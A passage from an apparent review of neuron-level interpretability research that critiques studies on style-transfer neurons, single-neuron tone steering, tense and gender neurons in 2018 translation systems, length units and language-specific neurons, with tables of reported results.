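It is less clear why the method improves fluency. Lai and colleagues argue that it detects target-style words whose probability jumped only because the source-style neurons were switched off, and makes those words less likely. But the formula favors words whose probability rises between the earlier layer and the final one, such as "purchase" in the example. It would make a target-style word less likely only if that word was already about as probable at the earlier layer as at the final one.

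The scores did improve, though. The next table compares the plain model with the full method, which combines deactivation and contrastive decoding. Content similarity is the LaBSE score.

| Direction | Style accuracy, plain | Style accuracy, full | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, full | Content similarity, plain | Content similarity, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0 | 80.8 | 93 | 91 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
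| Formal to informal | 11.2 | 14.4 | 88 | 81 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Toxic to neutral | 47.7 | 55.4 | 114 | 86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Neutral to toxic | 29.0 | 32.0 | 191 | 172 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Democratic to Republican | 35.5 | 37.8 | 88 | 85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Republican to Democratic | 48.2 | 50.3 | 68 | 67 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5 | 80.6 | 105 | 105 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Polite to impolite | 14.8 | 23.3 | 92 | 83 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
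| Shakespeare to modern | 63.8 | 73.4 | 198 | 152 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Modern to Shakespeare | 43.8 | 45.1 | 136 | 135 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Positive to negative | 76.4 | 77.9 | 177 | 174 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Negative to positive | 52.8 | 54.7 | 126 | 110 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 9.6 points, averaging 3.6. Only three directions gained more than 3.2 points: toxic to neutral, polite to impolite, and Shakespeare to modern English. Perplexity improved in all 12 directions. In the 70B version of Llama 3, accuracy rose slightly more, by 1.0 to 10.4 points, averaging 4.9.

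Lai and colleagues say that the method preserves the original meaning, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. They attribute the content scores in their main table to LaBSE in the text, but to a different network in an appendix. The appendix lists the LaBSE scores separately, and these fall in all 12 directions. Some loss is unavoidable for sentiment, and elsewhere part of it may only mean that the model copies its input less often. The drop from 0.70 to 0.54 for Shakespearean English is harder to dismiss, unless LaBSE handles archaic words poorly.

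Even with the full method, the model still does poorly at some of these tasks. When asked to make polite sentences impolite, it succeeded less than a quarter of the time. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference between directions to training data with far more polite and formal text than rude text, and to the model's tendency to give safe answers. Simpler approaches can do much better. In *RT-SFT* (2026), a related model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached a style accuracy of 79% on the same collection of toxic sentences when the prompt included five examples, and 91% to 94% after fine-tuning. A model given no examples is a weak baseline, though these figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and set-ups differ.

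### Separating the two steps

For two pairs of styles, Lai and colleagues measured deactivation and contrastive decoding separately. The figures are style accuracies in per cent.

| Direction | Plain model | Neurons off | Contrastive decoding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic to neutral | 47.67 | 52.63 | 46.82 | 55.36 |
| Neutral to toxic | 29.04 | 31.07 | 28.31 | 31.98 |
| Shakespeare to modern | 63.80 | 68.39 | 63.23 | 73.40 |
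| Modern to Shakespeare | 43.80 | 44.71 | 43.16 | 45.14 |

Contrastive decoding alone slightly lowered accuracy every time. Switching off neurons alone produced between about half and two thirds of the full gain, and the rest came from combining the two methods. So switching off neurons contributes to the result, but by less than a headline figure such as 9.6 points suggests.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of this contribution. Another table seems to show the same condition, with the source-style neurons off and no contrastive decoding, but gives 63.00% for Shakespeare to modern English instead of 68.39%. That would be 0.8 points worse than the plain model instead of 4.6 points better. For toxic to neutral, the two values are 49.78% and 52.63%.

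That other table is meant to test whether removing the neurons shared by the two styles helps. Accuracy is higher with removal in 11 of 12 directions, but the "without" column has exactly the same figures as the language-neuron method that Lai and colleagues used as a baseline. That method also selects neurons by a different rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the shared neurons. A cleaner test would use the same top-k lists with and without them.

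### The missing random control

Lai and colleagues report no experiment in which they switched off the same number of random neurons, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on choosing style neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), a study of grammar, included such a control, which made its result much more convincing. Switching off 5,228 neurons associated with grammatical categories changed the category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer.

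The control is especially important for style transfer because the plain model often copies its input. Almost any disturbance that stops the copying could turn some of these failures into successes, whether or not the deactivated neurons have anything to do with politeness. The full method did reduce copying, and polite to impolite is among the directions where deactivation alone helped most.

Two comparisons partly substitute for a random control. Switching off the target-style neurons, a set the same size as the source-style set, lowers accuracy, so disturbing the model is not enough to improve the transfer. Lai and colleagues also switched off the source-style neurons chosen by the language-neuron baseline mentioned above, and accuracy rose in five directions and fell in seven.

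The choice of neurons therefore matters, but neither comparison shows the effect of switching off a neutral set. A fair control would switch off random neurons, trying up to 20 set sizes and keeping the one that does best on validation data, because Lai and colleagues tuned the size of their own sets this way.

### A skill or a preference for certain words?

Switching off the neurons for a style makes the model better at rewriting sentences out of that style and worse at rewriting sentences into it. With the polite neurons off, the model gets better at turning polite sentences into impolite ones (from 14.80% to 19.37%) and worse at the reverse (from 79.50% to 65.50%). The impolite neurons and both sets of formality neurons follow the same pattern. This is what we would expect if each set makes one style more likely, whatever the task. If a set instead carried the skill of rewriting, switching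 it off should make rewriting worse in both directions.

The way Lai and colleagues chose the neurons also suggests that the neurons' effect may not be specific to rewriting. They used only texts in each style, without showing the model a rewriting task, and a neuron can be highly active on such texts because of their vocabulary or subject matter. A useful test would be to have the model write new text on a given topic, with no original sentence to change. If switching off the polite neurons made this text as impolite as the rewritten sentences, their effect would not be specific to rewriting.

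Three examples in the paper show that changing a text's style is not the same as rewriting it well. A style classifier could accept the full method's answer in each case, but all three answers have faults. For the input "It's hot, open the window", the plain model adds "please", a modest but correct change. The full method produces "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is polite, but the speaker now offers to open the window instead of asking someone else to do it, and the heat is no longer mentioned. In the second example, an informal message about exams, the full method produces a more compact sentence but drops the opening "I don't know". In the third, the plain model copies a complaint about a dry slice, while the full method turns it into "The slice was moist and taste good", which has the right sentiment but is ungrammatical.

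Other researchers have found neurons and features that also affect style mainly through words. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small labeled "Informal Language and Expressions". The tokens that contribute most to its activation include "kinda", "weird", "anyway", "annoying" and the contraction "'ll", but also "due", "With" and various word fragments, so the label fits only loosely. Even if the label were accurate, the neuron's response to informal words would not indicate how to replace them.

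Some writing techniques can't be reduced to such a list. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports single sparse autoencoder features that make a model use certain literary techniques on demand, such as defamiliarisation, which means describing familiar things as if they were strange. The same approach failed for free indirect discourse, in which the narrator presents a character's thoughts without marking them as such. The paper suggests that techniques of this kind depend on structure rather than vocabulary. Politeness also depends partly on structure, because it matters who asks whom to do what, as the window example shows.

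### Rhetoric, emotion and personality

Since 2024, researchers have also looked for neurons linked to other properties of a text or a speaker. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for neurons linked to four rhetorical devices (metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm) and six emotions. They counted how often each neuron was active on texts of each category and kept the most selective 1%. Then they switched these neurons off and tested whether the model could still recognise the category.

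Recognition improved in eight of the ten categories. Accuracy rose by 10.67 points for humour. Among the rhetorical devices, it fell only for sarcasm, by 4.17 points. A second intervention, which gave each selected neuron the average activation of the other neurons in its layer, also raised accuracy in seven categories. So these neurons respond selectively to a category, but apparently aren't necessary for the model to recognise it.

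Zheng and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They suspect that other neurons compensate when the selected ones are switched off, and they designed a method that weakens activations without setting them to zero. It starts with the 10% of neurons that best distinguish the category from other texts, and strengthens the intervention if accuracy on development data hasn't fallen. On separate test data, accuracy fell in all ten categories, by 4 to 14 points. But a procedure that increases the damage until accuracy drops will probably find a drop for many sets of neurons. Without a comparison to random neurons put through the same procedure, the result doesn't show that the selected ones are special. The experiments also test how well the model recognizes rhetoric, not how it uses rhetoric in writing.

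Enkhbayar's reported improvement for Melville's style came from removing 50 neurons in one layer of GPT-2. In further tests that removed neurons from up to four layers, the score got worse every time, by 2% to 21%. Given these results and the contradictory figures mentioned earlier, the study is weak evidence.

Emotion in a language model may depend mostly on a few neurons in each layer. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) prompted a model to express an emotion and measured how far its internal state pointed in the direction associated with that emotion. Zeroing the two to four most important neurons in each layer caused most of the drop in this measure, and zeroing 128 per layer added little. If style worked the same way, most of the thousands of neurons in a style-specific set would be unnecessary. However, the measure describes the model's internal state, and a large change there may have a smaller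 effect on what the model writes.

Personality research has come closest to a practical success. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. They found neurons for each trait by comparing its opposite poles, much as Lai and colleagues compared opposite styles. Changing these neurons' activations made a model express the trait about as well as fine-tuned models do. This is evidence that sets of neurons can control how a model presents itself when it writes freely. The results in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) call for more caution, because what the model wrote also depended on other mechanisms. The Big Five traits were easy to read from the model's internal state from the early layers onwards, and the neurons selective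 for them were most common in the middle layers.

### One neuron for a distant tone

All of these experiments on sets leave open whether one neuron can control a style. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, found one that can, at least for a certain tone in short chats. They wanted a fictional character, Sam, to sound guarded and noncommittal when texting a friend. For each of eight messages, such as "Can we meet again soon?", they wrote a guarded and an eager reply. They ran both through Qwen3.5-4B and ranked all 294,912 neurons by this score:

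score = average difference in activation × length of output vector / typical length of residual stream

Unlike the ranking by Lai and colleagues, this method accounts for how much a neuron adds to the residual stream. It also compares the two styles directly, so a neuron with nearly equal activations on both gets a low score. The researchers then tested candidates by raising their activations and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9.

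At the standard setting, they added a fixed amount to the neuron's activation at every token, a strong push that contributed a vector 30% as long as the typical residual stream. Three language models, unaware of the setting, rated how distant the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. The first rater's average rose from 1.17 to 2.92, while equally strong pushes on three random neurons from the same layer gave 1.50 to 1.83. The other two raters gave similar results. Pushing the neuron in the opposite direction barely changed the ratings in conversations, but the unsteered replies were already so warm that the ratings had little room to fall.

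Chawla and Dhiman also switched between the two directions within a conversation. The raters saw 18 to 21 of the 24 planned mood changes go the intended way, compared with 7 to 9 when the same schedule was applied to a random neuron. A reviewer who compared single replies blind often noticed no difference, but when there was a noticeable difference, the steered reply was more distant.

Steering the neuron had side effects. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials, but under the standard push it did so only once and otherwise avoided the question, for example with "Who cares about math". The effect was also unreliable, as one reply to news of a new job still began with "OMG that's insane". These were chat replies, where the model can say whatever suits the tone. Style transfer requires keeping the content of a given sentence, so a neuron that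 makes the model dodge questions would be a poor tool for it.

The search also showed that a supposed style neuron can easily turn out to be something simpler. A public catalogue listed a "Partner" neuron in the same model, but pushing it mainly inserted words like "partner" into the replies and did not make Sam sound like a partner. When Chawla and Dhiman first compared guarded replies with those of a typical AI assistant, the neurons they found had little effect or made Sam sound like a help desk. They found neuron 7515 only after writing both sets of replies in Sam's voice. What a neuron seems to represent depends heavily on which texts researchers compare.

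Three random neurons are also a small sample, which matters because a strong push on a single neuron can quite often change how a model presents itself. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue, pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Each neuron had only two replies, so at least 17,000 different neurons produced such a claim. Many output vectors can probably push the model away from its usual answer when amplified far enough, since it seems unlikely that thousands of neurons normally serve to give the model another identity.

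Neuron 7515 did better than the random neurons in its layer, so its effect on tone probably doesn't come only from disturbing the model in general. But Chawla and Dhiman did not set its activation to zero to test whether the model normally relies on it for a guarded tone. They also leave open whether steering with the neuron works better than a style vector or a sentence in the prompt describing Sam's personality. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), a style vector is the average of a layer's activations over texts in the target style minus the average over other styles. Adding this vector to the layer's activations steers the model without selecting any neurons.

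## What did single neurons control in systems built only to translate?

Chawla and Dhiman changed the tone of a chat by adjusting one neuron in a general language model. Eight years earlier, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues did something similar in networks that could only translate (*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, 2018). By changing one neuron, they could usually make a system write a verb in the present tense instead of the past. This is the clearest early test of single neurons in translation. They found neurons that control properties of a translation, but none that holds the ability to translate.

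### Eighteen small systems

Each system had an encoder, which processed the English sentence, and a decoder, which generated the translation. Both were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a vector from each word to the next. The encoder's top layer produced a vector of 500 numbers for every English word, and the decoder used these vectors to generate each word of the translation.

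Bau and colleagues call each of these 500 numbers a "neuron". Each is more like an entry in a transformer's residual stream than like the feed-forward neurons discussed so far. A single neuron can also matter more here, because the decoder receives it directly and the layer has only 500 of them.

The systems learned from United Nations documents. There were three systems for each target language (Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish), all translating from English, and three more that only reproduced the English sentence. Within each group of three, every system trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences.

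All 18 systems took English as input, so the researchers could run the same sentences through each and compare activations word by word. They expected that neurons that behave alike in separately trained systems probably matter for the task. Other researchers have since looked for shared neurons in general language models too.

### Ranking neurons by agreement between systems

The simplest ranking gives each neuron its highest correlation with any neuron in any other system:

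MaxCorr(neuron i in system m) = max |ρ(neuron i in system m, neuron j in system m′)|, over all j and all m′ ≠ m

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between two neurons' activations across all words. The formula ignores its sign because one system may mark the past tense with negative activations and another with positive ones.

A second version, MinCorr, finds the neuron's best match in each of the other systems and keeps the correlation of the weakest one. For example, if a neuron in one of three systems has a best match of 0.9 in the second and 0.3 in the third, its MaxCorr is 0.9 and its MinCorr is 0.3. A high MinCorr therefore requires a good match in every other system, not just one.

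Both scores miss a neuron if another system spreads the same information over many neurons. The regression ranking can catch such neurons because it predicts each neuron's activation from all 500 neurons of another system, then ranks the neurons with the smallest prediction errors highest. The last method, SVCCA, compares weighted combinations of neurons, called directions, rather than single neurons. It looks for the directions that correlate most strongly between two systems.

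Studying one system may not require the expense of training 18. In the 2019 version of their paper, Bau and colleagues also compared a finished system with earlier stages of its own training. For an English–Spanish system, 34 of the top 50 neurons found this way were also in the top 50 from the comparison with other systems.

### What happened when they erased neurons

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder on the whole sentence, set selected neurons to zero at every word, and then ran the decoder. In an English–Spanish system, erasing the top 10% (50 neurons) under the MaxCorr, MinCorr and regression rankings lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 10% lowered it by only 2 to 3. With SVCCA, erasing just five directions lowered it by 15 points, so the most damaging targets were combinations of neurons.

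*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), a companion study by largely the same team, found an even sharper contrast in larger encoders. Erasing the top 50 neurons, only 2.5% of the total, again lowered scores by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered them by 0.5. To check whether the ranking simply favoured neurons whose activations vary a lot, Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by variance. The two top-50 lists shared fewer than 10% of their neurons, and erasing the high-variance neurons did less damage.

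Agreement between systems is therefore a good guide to which neurons matter, but the size of the loss is harder to interpret. Comparing the top neurons with the bottom ones exaggerates their effect, because removing a random set would probably have done more damage than removing the bottom ones. Setting the activation to zero is also a poor way to remove some neurons. Dalvi and colleagues describe one whose activation is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero gives every word the value of a word in the middle of the sentence, which may do more harm than giving no information about position.

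### What the top neurons respond to

Bau and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's variation a word's position in the sentence explained, and how much the word itself explained. The table shows some of the top 20 neurons by MaxCorr in an English–Spanish system.

| Rank | Neuron | Explained by position | Explained by the word | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464 | 92% | 10% | Position in the sentence |
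| 3 | 260 | 0.7% | 94% | Conjunctions such as "and" and "or" |
| 9 | 221 | 1% | 30% | Beginnings and interiors of noun phrases |
| 13 | 120 | 0.1% | 84% | Plural nouns |
| 14 | 269 | 0.1% | 80% | Gender of the Spanish noun |
| 15 | 232 | 0.6% | 31% | Text inside brackets or quotation marks |
| 18 | 210 | 0.6% | 45% | Dates |

The methods rank different kinds of neurons highly. Position neurons make up 13 of the top 20 under MinCorr but only 4 under MaxCorr. Regression and especially SVCCA tend to find information about which word is present. Bau and colleagues suggest that a few neurons can represent position because it is simple, whereas a word has many properties, which the network spreads over many neurons.

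Neuron 269 is strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose Spanish equivalents are feminine, and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose equivalents are masculine. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the encoder has apparently learned to represent the gender of a word's Spanish equivalent before the decoder produces any output.

Labels like these need some caution, because a neuron can seem to represent grammar when it mostly reflects individual words. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the part of speech of English words from a translation encoder's neurons. It was right 93.5% of the time, but giving each word its most frequent part of speech was already right 91.6% of the time. The number of neurons involved also varied with the property, from a couple for months to several dozen for nouns and verbs.

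The tense neuron that Bau and colleagues describe in an English–Arabic system seems to respond to more than word endings. It is positive on "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative on "published" and the irregular "held". However, it makes mistakes on nouns that end in "s", such as "videos". Its F1 score for detecting tense was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, uses the term "switch neuron" for a neuron that is positive for the present tense and negative for the past.

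The closest counterparts of this neuron in the other translation systems had correlations of 0.18 to 0.69, ignoring the sign. In the three systems that only copied English, they were 0.03, 0.19 and 0.33. Bau and colleagues conclude that tense emerges in systems that translate but not in those that copy, but their updated results don't fully support this. In one of the copying systems, the counterpart was the best tense detector of all 500 neurons. Its F1 score of 0.51 was higher than those of the counterparts in seven of the translation systems.

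### Changing the tense of a verb

A neuron that detects tense might have no influence on the translation, so Bau and colleagues tested whether they could control tense in an English–Spanish system:

1. They labelled the tense of verbs in the English sentences and their translations, and used an alignment program to match each English word with its translation.
2. For every encoder neuron, they tested how well its activation at the English verb predicted the tense of the matching Spanish word, and chose the best neuron.
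3. They encoded a sentence, overwrote this neuron's activation at the verb, and let the decoder translate.
4. They labelled the new translation and counted a success if the word matched to the verb had the desired tense.

The new activation was

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the original tense and μ₂ its average for the desired one. With these definitions, β has to be negative to move towards the desired tense. Suppose the average is −0.2 for the past and 0.3 for the present. A β of −1 sets the neuron to 0.3, the normal value for the present, and a β of −2 sets it to 0.8, well beyond it.

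The table shows the results at the best setting they tried.

| Original tense | New: past | New: present | New: both | New: neither | Total | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 | 67% |
| Present | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 | 49% |

Changing one neuron at one word produced the desired tense in about two thirds of cases in one direction and half in the other. Only 7% to 8% of the verbs kept their original tense. Most of the failures were translations with no tensed word, which Bau and colleagues count as a partial success. The table doesn't include the original translations, so some of these verbs may already have had an untensed translation before the change.

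The change lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the reference translations keep the original tense and even a correct switch to another tense lowers the score. The rest of the sentence must therefore have stayed largely the same. Bau and colleagues don't report, for comparison, how often overwriting a random neuron to a similar degree changes the tense.

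They also give examples in which setting a tense neuron changed the translation of "supported" to the present in all five target languages, but this required values of −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, although the output of a standard LSTM neuron always lies between −1 and 1. Examples with such extreme values show that the decoder's choice of tense can depend on the neuron, but not that it normally does. The evidence is better for Russian and Spanish, where values of −1 and 0 were enough. The Chinese translation changed to an expression meaning "is supporting", since Chinese doesn't usually mark tense.

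### Why were number and gender harder?

Bau and colleagues used the same procedure to change nouns between singular and plural, and between masculine and feminine. Their best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, even though they changed five neurons in each case. Changing more than five did not help. They conjecture that the network distributes number and gender over more neurons than it does tense.

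This is plausible, but the failure of larger sets counts against it somewhat. If the information were merely spread over 20 neurons, changing 20 should work better than changing 5, unless the changes interfere with one another. Plural nouns are also a problem for the explanation, because number was much harder to control even though a single neuron can carry a lot of information about it. Neuron 120 detected plural nouns in the English text with an F1 score of 0.85, well above the 0.66 of the English–Arabic tense neuron.

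Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a similar gap between the information neurons carry and the information a model uses. They ranked the 768 neurons (vector entries) of M-BERT, a multilingual model, in three ways by their relevance to grammatical properties in nine languages. Two rankings used trained classifiers, and the third compared a neuron's average activations, for example on singular and plural words. The third ranking was not the best at picking neurons that predict a property, but the neurons it picked had more influence on the model's predictions. The 2018 decoders may also have relied on other sources for number, such as the surrounding words, even when one neuron represented it clearly.

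The system can't switch gender as it switches tense, because a Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender, so it has to find another noun. In one example, it replaced the feminine "cuestiones" (questions) with the masculine "temas" (topics), which works well. In another, it changed "las partes interesadas" (the interested parties) to "los partidos interados", in which the noun now means political parties and the adjective is misspelt. The 21% success rate may be due as much to Spanish vocabulary as to how the network stores gender.

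*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses sets of neurons and reports that gender-related neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 cluster in a few layers. On one of its two data sets, the method selected very few neurons in Llama 3.1, mostly in the first layer and the last few. This makes it less likely that gender is always widely distributed, although writing about men and women is a different problem from choosing Spanish nouns.

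### Neurons that track length

Two years earlier, Shi, Knight and Yuret studied how an LSTM system determines when to stop in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (2016), and found units that track length. These units are closely related to position neurons, since a neuron that counts words holds the sentence's length when it reaches the last word.

It is less clear how much a single unit contributed. Bau and colleagues cite the paper for length-specific neurons, but *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) says that the same paper failed to find single units for length. The paper itself attributes the behaviour to a group of units, so it is safer not to speak of one length neuron.

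Moon and colleagues looked for length information in general language models. As a model wrote a one-sentence summary, they tried to predict from its internal vectors how many tokens it had already written. The output of the attention heads in the second layer gave the best predictions. In Llama-2-13B, all 5,120 entries of this output together explained 94% to 99% of the variation in the token count. The best single entry explained 38% when the prompt gave exact lengths, and at most 14% otherwise. These entries are not feed-forward neurons either.

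Changing a few of them still affected the output. In one example, the model normally wrote a seven-word summary. When Moon and colleagues multiplied the ten entries most closely related to length by −10, the summary grew to 19 words and repeated most of the original sentence. When they multiplied the same entries by 5, the summary stayed at seven words but became garbled: "Armenian midfielder may miss Russia against match". Multiplying the ten least related entries by the same numbers changed nothing. The entries they had found using summaries also affected length in translation and storytelling, so they are not specific to translation.

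The method failed in models with grouped-query attention, in which attention heads share some of their calculations, unless Moon and colleagues fine-tuned the models first. Llama 3 uses this design. A result about single units in one network can therefore fail to hold even in a fairly similar one.

### A property of the translation or the ability to translate?

Bau and colleagues slightly raised the activation of a neuron that controls grammatical number at the word "parties" in "The interested parties". The Spanish translation changed from "Las partes interesadas" to "La parte interesada". The article and adjective became singular too, although the researchers had changed the neuron only at the noun. They attribute this to how well the decoder had learned Spanish. The neuron supplied the information that the noun is singular, and the rest of the system chose the words and made them agree.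 When the researchers raised the activation further, the translation became "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but meaningless.

The erasure experiments don't reveal a translation neuron either. Bau and colleagues erased neurons only in the encoder, which deprives the decoder of information about the English sentence. They left the decoder, which produces the translation, to future work. They also erased neurons in growing groups that contained detectors of position, conjunctions and brackets. A decoder that loses all this information at once will translate badly even if its knowledge of both languages is intact.

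Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by how well they predicted a word's part of speech or semantic type, then erased them in that order. This damaged translation less than erasing the neurons that different systems shared, so the neurons that best predict grammar are not necessarily the most important for translation.

### From translation systems to language models

General language models have since taken over much of the field. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems for the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The organisers had added 24 of these, which were language models and online translation services. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the general models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 came second and third in the automatic scores for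 English to Kannada, behind a system with 7 billion parameters.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, entered in all 23 translation directions, in which language models repeatedly refine a translation and then vote on the best version. Even new systems with a separate encoder and decoder may start from a language model. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, builds both its encoder and its decoder from one.

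Dedicated translation systems are still useful. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) presents a translation model built on a language model that beats NLLB-54B, a large dedicated system, on COMET. But in *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026), small language models run on a user's own computer scored below the best dedicated system in every target language on chrF++, which counts matching words and runs of characters. The gap was small for Spanish and larger for Germanic languages, and some differences disappeared on COMET.

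The move from translation-only systems to general models makes neuron experiments harder to interpret. The 2018 systems did nothing but translate, so any neuron that mattered was important for translation. In a general model, such a neuron may be important for producing any fluent text. Researchers can also now steer grammatical properties such as number and tense through sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons.

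General models also have to select an output language, which the older systems never had to do. The decoder of an English–Spanish system had learned to write only Spanish, while a general model can answer in any of dozens of languages. What it has learned about vocabulary and grammar helps only once it has selected the right language.

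## What do neurons that respond to one language contribute to translation?

When translating, a general language model can get the meaning right but the language wrong, or the reverse. Since 2024, researchers have identified language-specific neurons, which are active mainly on text in one language. Changing them can switch a model's output language, sometimes very reliably. There is less evidence that they help carry meaning, partly because few experiments have measured this.

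### Two ways of finding the neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through Llama 2 and other models. They used seven languages and recorded how often each neuron was active in each. They count a neuron as active when its gate number is positive, and they ignore the linear input that also affects the full activation. Then they compute the language activation probability entropy (LAPE):

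LAPE = −Σ p′ log p′

Here p′ is the neuron's activation probability in one language divided by the sum of its probabilities in all languages, and Σ sums over all languages. The score is low when most of the activity falls in one or two languages. For example, a neuron that is active on 80% of French tokens, 10% of English tokens and 10% of Chinese tokens has a score of 0.64, compared with 1.10 for a neuron that is equally active in all three.

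A neuron active on 0.8%, 0.1% and 0.1% of tokens in three languages would also score 0.64, although it is rarely active. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and drop those that are rarely active in any language. To be kept in the 70B version of Llama 2, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language.

This left about 23,000 neurons in the 70B model. English had only 836, while each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154. Most of the neurons were near the beginning or end of the network. The second layer had about 7,000 and each of the last four layers had more than 1,000, but layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each.

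Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treat each neuron as a classifier, much like the skill-neuron method. To find German neurons, they take 500 texts in each of six languages and rank all 3,000 by the neuron's average activation. The neuron's score is its average precision, which is 1 if the 500 German texts come first and about 0.17 if the order is random. They keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron whose activation is always lowest on German texts also distinguishes German from the other languages.

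They also define neurons more broadly, counting 1.36 million in Llama-2-7B. The model's feed-forward layers have only about 352,000, which means many of the neurons they count must be elsewhere, for example in the attention heads. Even so, they too found most language-specific neurons in the first and last few layers.

Both methods use ordinary text in each language, so they can't establish that a neuron helps to write the language or translate into it.

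### Switching the neurons off

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero and had Llama-2-70B answer open-ended questions in six languages. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

| Language of the questions | No neurons off | Random neurons off | Its own neurons off | Neurons of the most damaging other language off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
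| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Removing a language's own neurons lowered its score by 26% to 43%, while removing random neurons made little difference. But the Spanish neurons were almost as important for French as the French ones. Chinese and Japanese shared about 25% of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages have in common.

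A single rating doesn't measure an answer's language and content separately, but one example suggests that control of the language suffered more. When asked in simplified Chinese to describe reaching the top of Mount Everest, the model without its Chinese neurons began in traditional characters, repeated its first sentence in English, and spelled parts of the mountain's name in Latin letters. The text was garbled, but it still described a proud climber on the summit.

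### Forcing a language

Llama 2 often answers in English when the question is in another language. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the question language's neurons to their average for that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 73% to 90% for French. GPT-4's ratings of the answers' content rose slightly in five languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese.

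Kojima and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B to translate 100 English sentences into "a target language", without naming it, while fixing the selected neurons at their median activations for one language. The table shows the percentage of outputs in that language and the BLEU score.

| Language of the neurons | In that language, before | In that language, after | BLEU, before | BLEU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
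| German | 0 | 66 | 2.6 | 17.7 |
| Spanish | 4 | 77 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| Japanese | 0 | 58 | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| French | 1 | 58 | 4.1 | 21.5 |
| Chinese | 1 | 76 | 1.0 | 11.5 |

The neurons supplied the missing information about which language to write in. Many outputs must have been real translations, because BLEU scores rose and random German sentences would match few of the reference's words. But the model could already translate without the intervention, scoring 32.8 when the prompt named German.

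Fixing the German neurons in the same way steered two weaker models towards German but didn't make them translate. XGLM-564M wrote 38% of its outputs in German, but its BLEU score stayed at 0, and it tended to write the word "Deutsch". BLOOM-1b7 reached 56% German, but its BLEU score stayed at 1.3 because it wrote unrelated text or repeated the source.

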